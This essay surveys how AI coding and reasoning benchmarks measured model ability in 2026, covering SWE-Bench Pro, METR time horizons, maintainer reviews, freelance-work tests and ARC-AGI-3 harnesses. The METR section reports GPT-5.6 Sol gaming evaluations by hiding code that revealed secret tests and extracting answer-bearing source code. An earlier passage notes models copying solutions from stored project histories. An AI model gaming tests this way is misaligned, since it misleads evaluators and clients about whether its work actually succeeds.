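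OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro within the year. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were a larger part of the problem than in the first audit, and the engineers found them in 9.4% of tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

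If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which scores 80.3%, must have earned at least ten percentage points on broken tasks. But even if it passed every broken task without deserving to, it still passed about 72% of the sound ones, which account for the other 50 points. Some of those solutions may have come from memory or copying, but flawed tasks alone can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%.

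### Scores in late 2026

Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to improve. The table shows scores that OpenAI published in September 2026. It includes two software engineering tests as well as Terminal-Bench, the command-line test.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
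| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

Gemini scores within a third of a point of Astra on DeepSWE but only a third as high as Astra on Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5.1 is second on Terminal-Bench and last on DeepSWE. Some of this may be due to noise or a poor fit with a harness, and OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about clean code on FrontierCode. Still, if a model's score on one coding test predicts its score on another so poorly, it is weak evidence about abilities unrelated to code.

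Other tests use a different format from SWE-bench. In *ITBench-AA*, agents must find out why a computer system failed, and an agent that misses any of the causes scores zero for that incident. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports a best score of 46.7%, by Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than those in the table.

In SlopCodeBench, agents have to keep extending code that they wrote themselves. Snorkel AI argues that a test like SWE-bench lets a model rely on design decisions that people have already made, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agent has to work with its own. By the strict count, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other leading models solve only about 12% to 16% of the benchmark. A one-off test can't detect when a passing patch makes later changes harder.

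### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Models can't have memorized the answers to new tasks, but those tasks usually still involve Python and well-known libraries. To test models in unfamiliar languages, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked for solutions in five languages invented mostly for fun. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers on it. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

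The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the rare languages, with the manual in the prompt, the highest score in any language was 11.2%. GPT-5.4 reached it in Befunge-98, where the program is laid out on a grid, with up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four levels. Giving GPT-5.4 eight attempts instead of one raised its average only from 1.5% to 2.5%, so bad luck was not the reason for the low scores. The first version of *EsoLang-Bench*, from March 2026, presented such results as a sign that models' coding ability was far narrower than it looked.

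That conclusion was too quick, because the languages are very awkward to write in as well as rare, and Sharma and Chopra themselves consider the awkwardness the more important cause of the difficulty. Most people who write excellent Python would also struggle to write Brainfuck by hand.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested the same problems on agents that could keep files and run code any number of times. The study left out one language because programs written in it ran too slowly, so the last column of the table is the average over the other four.

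| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Rare languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 went from failing almost every problem to solving almost every one. Both it and Opus 4.6 succeeded mostly by not writing directly in the strange languages. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus first wrote a program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, which was 13 times as long as the first attempt and passed every test. Nobody had suggested this method. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited it, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64.

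The models did well by turning each problem into a Python problem, which could mean they still depend on familiar material. But a good engineer would do the same, and writing a program that generates code in the new language takes some understanding of that language. Even without this method, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, about six times its best score in the first study. The weaker agents couldn't copy the method from a written description. Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems after reading one, but solved 64 when given ready-made Python tools. Haiku solved only 7 even with the tools.

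The table is the most useful evidence in either study on whether a coding score shows wider competence. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 are only 1.4 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, and an employer would have treated them as equals, but they are 88 points apart on unfamiliar languages. The two ran in different harnesses, but Opus and GPT-5.4 did about as well when they used Kimi's. The ordinary score was thus compatible with both a great ability to adapt and hardly any. The table also shows that the sceptical reading of the March results no longer holds for the best models. GPT-5.4 has since had several successors, but its score was already nearly perfect, so this version of the test can't measure how much better they are.

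### Programming contests

Contest problems are new to everyone. At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system had the same problems and time limit, and sent its programs to an official judge. It solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. Google's Gemini solved 10, including one that, according to Google DeepMind (2025), no university team solved.

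Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company used general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the ICPC. The system's first submission was correct for 11 problems. One of the models chose which programs to submit, so the system could tell good solutions from bad ones without help from the judge. The hardest problem took nine submissions, and the judge's verdicts helped the system solve it.

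This result is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat code they have seen. It is weaker evidence of generality than the lack of special training for the test suggests, because reasoning models already practise on problems of this kind.

A more recent paper, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026), shows how much such practice can achieve. It describes a system trained on 22,000 selected problems. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, the system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' rules, while the best human scored 498.27. On the 2025 problems, a much smaller model's score rose from 130 to 291 after the training, and to 468 with a procedure that repeatedly tested and improved its programs. A gold medal required 438.3. The small model's score would be extraordinary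 for a teenager, but few people would call the model a general intelligence. Chollet warned about this kind of skill, which comes from extensive training and is not evidence of general intelligence.

### Proofs instead of tests

Even a contest judge tries only some of the possible inputs, because trying them all would take too long. A program that reads eight bytes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take over 500,000 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input. A second program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof and rejects a faulty argument, however confidently it is written.

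Verifying software has always been difficult because it takes so much labour. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software random inputs to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random inputs had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

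Writing these proofs is better evidence of coding skill than any score on SWE-bench. A model can't pass by recalling a fix, because most of these proofs did not exist before. It also can't pass just because there were too few tests, since proving that compiled code never crashes requires establishing what it does at every step, including in cases its developers never thought about.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee. The proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that it gives the right answer. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could meet the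 same requirement. The seL4 proof was much more ambitious because it covered what the system does. Claude did prove one result of that stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows the published standard.

A few weeks earlier, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote *The proof is in the spec* about another project in which Claude had used formal methods to find bugs. They argued more generally that the hard part is now writing the specification, which states what the program should do and which assumptions are safe. They have a stake in this because they work for a company that sells verification, but they welcome AI-written proofs and use AI for their own. For the 123 libraries, existing OSS-Fuzz tests supplied most of the specification. Most software doesn't have a written specification, and a programmer usually has to work one out with customers who aren't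 sure what they want.

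## Long software projects and paid work

Most coding tests give a model one well-defined task and end when it submits an answer. Paid programmers often work on one project for days or weeks, and then somebody has to accept the result. A high score on short tasks is weak evidence that a model can do this kind of work, because small chances of a mistake add up over a long project, as they did with treatment plans.

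### Measuring a task by how long people take

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

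1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
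3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

For a task of length *t*, the curve has this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

This formula is like the one for the Spanish exam questions, except that human time is the proxy for difficulty. The number *b* is how far the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

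虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. It describes these figures as the time Astra can work independently, a common misreading. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The figures are also second-hand, so they are better for showing how the horizon shortens at higher reliability than for ranking Astra.

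At 50%, the odds of success are 1:1 and the log-odds are zero. At 80%, the odds are 4:1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the length by 10.3, or about 3.36 doublings. So *b* is 1.39 / 3.36, or about 0.41, and each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third.

The table shows what this curve predicts for tasks of other lengths. For comparison, the last column assumes a constant risk of ruining the job per hour's worth of human work, set so that the agent also succeeds on half of the 12-hour tasks.

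| Human time | Fitted curve | Constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 84% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 71% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

The fitted curve is much flatter, so the agent fails surprisingly often on short tasks but succeeds surprisingly often on long ones. One possible reason is that it corrects some of its mistakes, so not every mistake makes the task fail. Another is that tasks differ in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture, and some short ones are beyond the model.

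METR found evidence for the second explanation in GPT-5's results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. On the rest, its results varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern with medical records. Trying again therefore helps with some tasks, but on many others the agent will fail again.

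An employer who needs better than 50% reliability has to give Astra much shorter jobs. On these figures, its horizon at 80% reliability is a tenth of its horizon at 50%. If the same curve continued, the horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90% reliability and 19 seconds at 99%. The last figure is not a literal estimate. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could determine the result.

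The 18-minute figure is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. A model that can do three-minute tasks can therefore nearly do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger step, even though both are tenfold increases.

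### How exact the horizons are

The table gives 50% horizons for some well-known models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
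| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The newest models have the widest intervals because METR has too few tasks that they fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other lengths are estimates. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally either. 虎嗅网 gives the same figure for Astra, but this is no reason to think the two models are equally capable.

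The estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. METR (2026) found that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models in the table are somewhat high. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some professionals fail are harder than they appear from the successful attempts alone.

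METR also has to decide how to count runs in which a model cheats. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs. Finding such loopholes takes skill, but a client who wanted a working program would not accept the result.

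The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. In METR's original data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the newer task suite, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days. ErnestScribbler's changes never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. That makes sense, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong if METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

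Horizons have also grown faster than people who follow them closely expected. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can usually score the result. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's full day of work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

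Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The choice of tasks matters even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times its horizon on METR's tasks.

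*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work with AI. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam compares these with a figure of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's, and concludes that charts based on METR's data badly mislead people about what AI can do.

The gap is real, but a ratio of 133 overstates it. The 26.7 hours are extrapolated by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR's units. When Naam matches the models, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 33. If Astra's 80% horizon is 70 minutes, OpenAI's 12 minutes are about a sixth of that, though the two figures may not describe the same model. Real work also includes some requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. Even a sixfold gap would matter a lot to someone deciding whether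 an agent can replace an employee.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. For example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are getting better at this work. METR rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

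### Would the maintainers accept it?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes become part of the code. A change that passes every test can still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore the project's conventions. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches had already passed SWE-bench's grading program. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

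The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of these rejections were a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated the human patches on average as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%.

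Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grading program. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem at all. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

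The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. That is fair if the model is judged as a tool, but a competent colleague doesn't usually need to be told to follow the style of the surrounding code. The result therefore counts against treating code as finished because it passes its tests.

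The newest model in the review dates from September 2025. FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, is designed to measure whether code is fit to merge, and its error rate for accepting bad code is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. AI Beat (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on a wider set of 150. By September 2026, several models were scoring above 50% on the main set of a newer version. Models can therefore write mergeable code much of the time, but someone still has to check which code is fit to merge.

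### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests more directly whether anyone would pay for AI agents' work. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, including design, architecture and video as well as software. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its result to be at least as good as the professional's, so a promising draft with a serious flaw gets no credit.

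The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This increase is probably the strongest evidence of broad progress in paid work, because the projects are varied and nobody designed them to be easy for a computer to grade. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 21%. An earlier version of Fable had scored close to Astra on most of OpenAI's coding tests, so models with similar benchmark scores may differ a lot in how often they finish a project properly.

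An agent can be worth using long before it is reliable. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, an attempt by an agent costs $20, and checking the result takes $50 of the client's time. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the client otherwise hires the professional, the average cost is:

$70 + (1 − *p*) × $500

If the agent succeeds on 2.5% of projects, trying it first costs about $558 on average, so hiring the professional straight away is cheaper. At a 41.3% success rate, the average falls to about $364, a saving of more than a quarter. Trying the agent first starts to save money at a success rate of 14%, as long as the client can recognise bad work. Clients could therefore have good reason to adopt Fable 5.2 even though it fell short of the professional on more than half of these projects, so rapid adoption would be poor evidence that a system meets OpenAI's economic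 definition of AGI.

Favourable reports from users also call for caution. Latent Space, which covers AI engineering, compares hiring a person at $200 to $1,000 a day with paying $100 for two days of Astra's work, which includes building benchmarks, handling budgets and collecting human ratings. It concludes that OpenAI can automate much of its own AI engineering. 虎嗅网 points out that nearly all the positive examples around the launch came from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. Their accounts may be accurate, but people describe their successes more often than their failures, so these accounts can't establish a success rate.

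### More code, but not as many releases

If models write code that people accept, programmers who use them should produce more. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. Two studies from 2026 found large increases in output, at least as measured by the amount of code.

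*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly rubbish. However, developers can meet a target by splitting one change into two. Companies also seldom reverse code for poor style alone, so many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for style would not have counted as failures by this measure.

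Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). There was no matching rise in downloads.

It is tempting to blame the models for the difference, but perfect code could produce the same numbers. Writing code is only part of making a release. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and talk to customers. If coding takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by this factor:

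1 / (1 − *s* + *s* / 2.8)

With *s* at 36%, the factor is 1.30, which matches the increase in releases. Even instant coding would raise output by only 56% in such a company. A large rise in activity could therefore produce only a small rise in releases even if nothing were wrong with the code. The calculation doesn't prove that coding takes 36% of the time, or that the extra code was good. Downloads depend on how much new software people want, which is a poor measure of a model's intelligence.

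The organization is not the whole explanation either. When a company hires more engineers and review becomes the bottleneck, it can ask some of them to review. A model with an engineer's full range of abilities could also switch to reviewing. Companies don't let models do this partly out of caution, because they need someone to answer for the product, but models' weaker results on tasks that need judgment suggest that ability is part of the reason too. Counting code changes cannot separate the two causes, but one could do so by giving agents authority over the whole process in some teams and comparing those teams' releases with those of ordinary teams.

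### Reliability where nothing signals a mistake

Long tasks require abilities that an exam barely tests, such as keeping to a plan, noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. These abilities would be useful in almost any job, so the rise from minutes to hours supports premise 3, the carry-over from people to models, better than a few more points on a test of writing short functions would.

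How far the support extends depends on how the agent finds out that it has made a mistake. Software gives unusually quick and clear feedback, because a program crashes or a test fails within seconds. Someone who plans a course or runs a department may wait months for a sign that something is wrong, and the sign may be ambiguous. Fable 5.2 had no failing test to alert it when it produced its dull version of Auden's literature course.

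虎嗅网 describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months and fell behind on the rent, and the AI granted staff time off indiscriminately. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and one shop is not enough to estimate a success rate. But granting leave indiscriminately is a mistake that triggers no immediate error message, and a model's long horizon on software tasks gives little information about how often it would make such a mistake.

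## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

A new medical exam still covers familiar diseases, and programming languages invented as jokes still have manuals. A model that does well at either may have learned to handle new problems, or its training data may have covered so many old ones that few are new to it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need tasks whose rules no model could have learned beforehand.

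The best-known tasks of this kind are the ARC-AGI tests. François Chollet began them in 2019 to measure intelligence, which he defines as efficient learning. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games.

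### A game without instructions

A model playing one of these games receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, written out as text. It also receives a list of up to seven legal actions, drawn from five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The prompt, given in ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing tells the model what the keys do, which coloured blob it controls or what counts as winning.

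In the public game ls20, for example, the player has to turn a symbol until it matches a target, and on some levels change its colour, before carrying it there. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. Players can learn these rules only by pressing keys and watching what changes.

The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to win by luck, and later ones combine everything the player should have learned.

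### How the scoring works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a model takes on a level with a human figure, which is roughly the median among first-time players who completed that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. Later levels weigh more, since each level's weight is its number. Suppose a game has five levels with a human figure of 10 actions each, and a model takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four but never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is:

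(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%

Squaring heavily penalizes slow play, but a model can score under 1% only if it leaves most of the levels unfinished. In its official runs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, and a level completed at that pace still earns 4%. A model that completed every level that slowly would therefore score about 4%.

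When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. An ordinary adult would probably fall well short of 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the game completed. OpenAI estimates from these records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

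### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two later models, which did no better. Early in one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking the games for ones in its training data, and played one of them, ls20, as if it were Breakout.

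In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, and it made no progress because it kept the same assumption. The first level alone would have suggested that it understood the game.

The table gives the official scores on private games under ARC Prize's two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize first reported in September, uses the memory features each company has built for its own models. The figures come from ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

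| Month (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% without naming the harness for either. Fable's score presumably came from the adapter, because its standard score is much lower. Some new models score much lower, with Grok 4.7 from September at 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 from October at 2.8%, though they too may have run under different harnesses.

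The July results are easier to compare because both models used the standard harness. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 both scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% against 90.4%). On the games, however, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6. As with the coding tests, a model's score on one test was a poor guide to its score on another, even though the same organisation built both tests.

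#### Astra's notes

Astra's recordings look very different from those of the spring models. Under the standard harness, a model can pass notes to itself from one move to the next, and ARC Prize found that Astra had filled them with a shorthand it had invented. One game has mechanisms that lengthen and shorten. Astra wrote a plan to adjust two of them in a certain order as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are colours. Another entry, `9−=(39,4)`, recorded the position of the control that shortens mechanism 9. In a different game, `P=(24,20), empty, facing west` gave the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

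Astra used this notation without being prompted to. ARC Prize has seen other models do something similar but considers Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. The notes also address the weakness it had diagnosed in GPT-5.5, which would list the right idea among several others but never settle on it. By writing a line of this shorthand, Astra commits to a definite account of what the objects are and how they move, which the next observation can contradict. The style may well come from training on code, since programmers often use such abbreviations, but Astra had to discover the game's rules by playing.

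ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need far more actions than people do. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human figure. The score does not account for computation, however, and Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the private test set of 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

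### What the harness keeps

Astra's two September scores are 37 points apart, although the model and the games were the same. The scores differ because of what information was kept from one move to the next.

The standard harness shows the model its past moves and notes but discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI criticized this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and also pointed out that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most the last 42 pictures. Many levels take more than 42 moves.

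The adapter keeps the private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces the older part with a summary instead of deleting it.

OpenAI's case is that throwing the reasoning away makes a model work out the game afresh on every turn, and that nobody uses its models this way. It trains them with their reasoning retained, and ChatGPT works the same way. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two memory settings switched on, using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI obviously wanted a better score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra on the private games support it:

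| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning helps a lot when the model has to reconstruct the game each turn, but hardly at all when it can remember earlier turns. In the top row, Astra did better under the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it reasoned in the visible reply instead, which the harness preserves. The jump to 96.7% in that row is also odd. If Astra had no private reasoning to keep, most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a better record of earlier events in the game.

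ARC Prize keeps the standard harness partly because a common interface, unlike company-specific adapters, makes models from different companies comparable. The other reason is that ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

Its third argument in March was that people can put their own intelligence into a harness. It gave the example of a harness built at Duke University. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with this harness and zero without it. On another game, the model scored zero either way. The harness had evidently supplied something that suited the first game, so the high score there was little evidence of the model's ability to learn a new game.

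That is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies, but the adapter contains no information about how to play. OpenAI designed its memory features for ordinary chats and programming. Letting a model remember its own reasoning is not much like giving it hints. The human testers had no notepad and could not run code, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter score therefore seems the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

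TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This matters less because buyers can assemble the same system, since TNW itself says that any developer can use the features involved. Its other complaint is harder to answer. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in two months.

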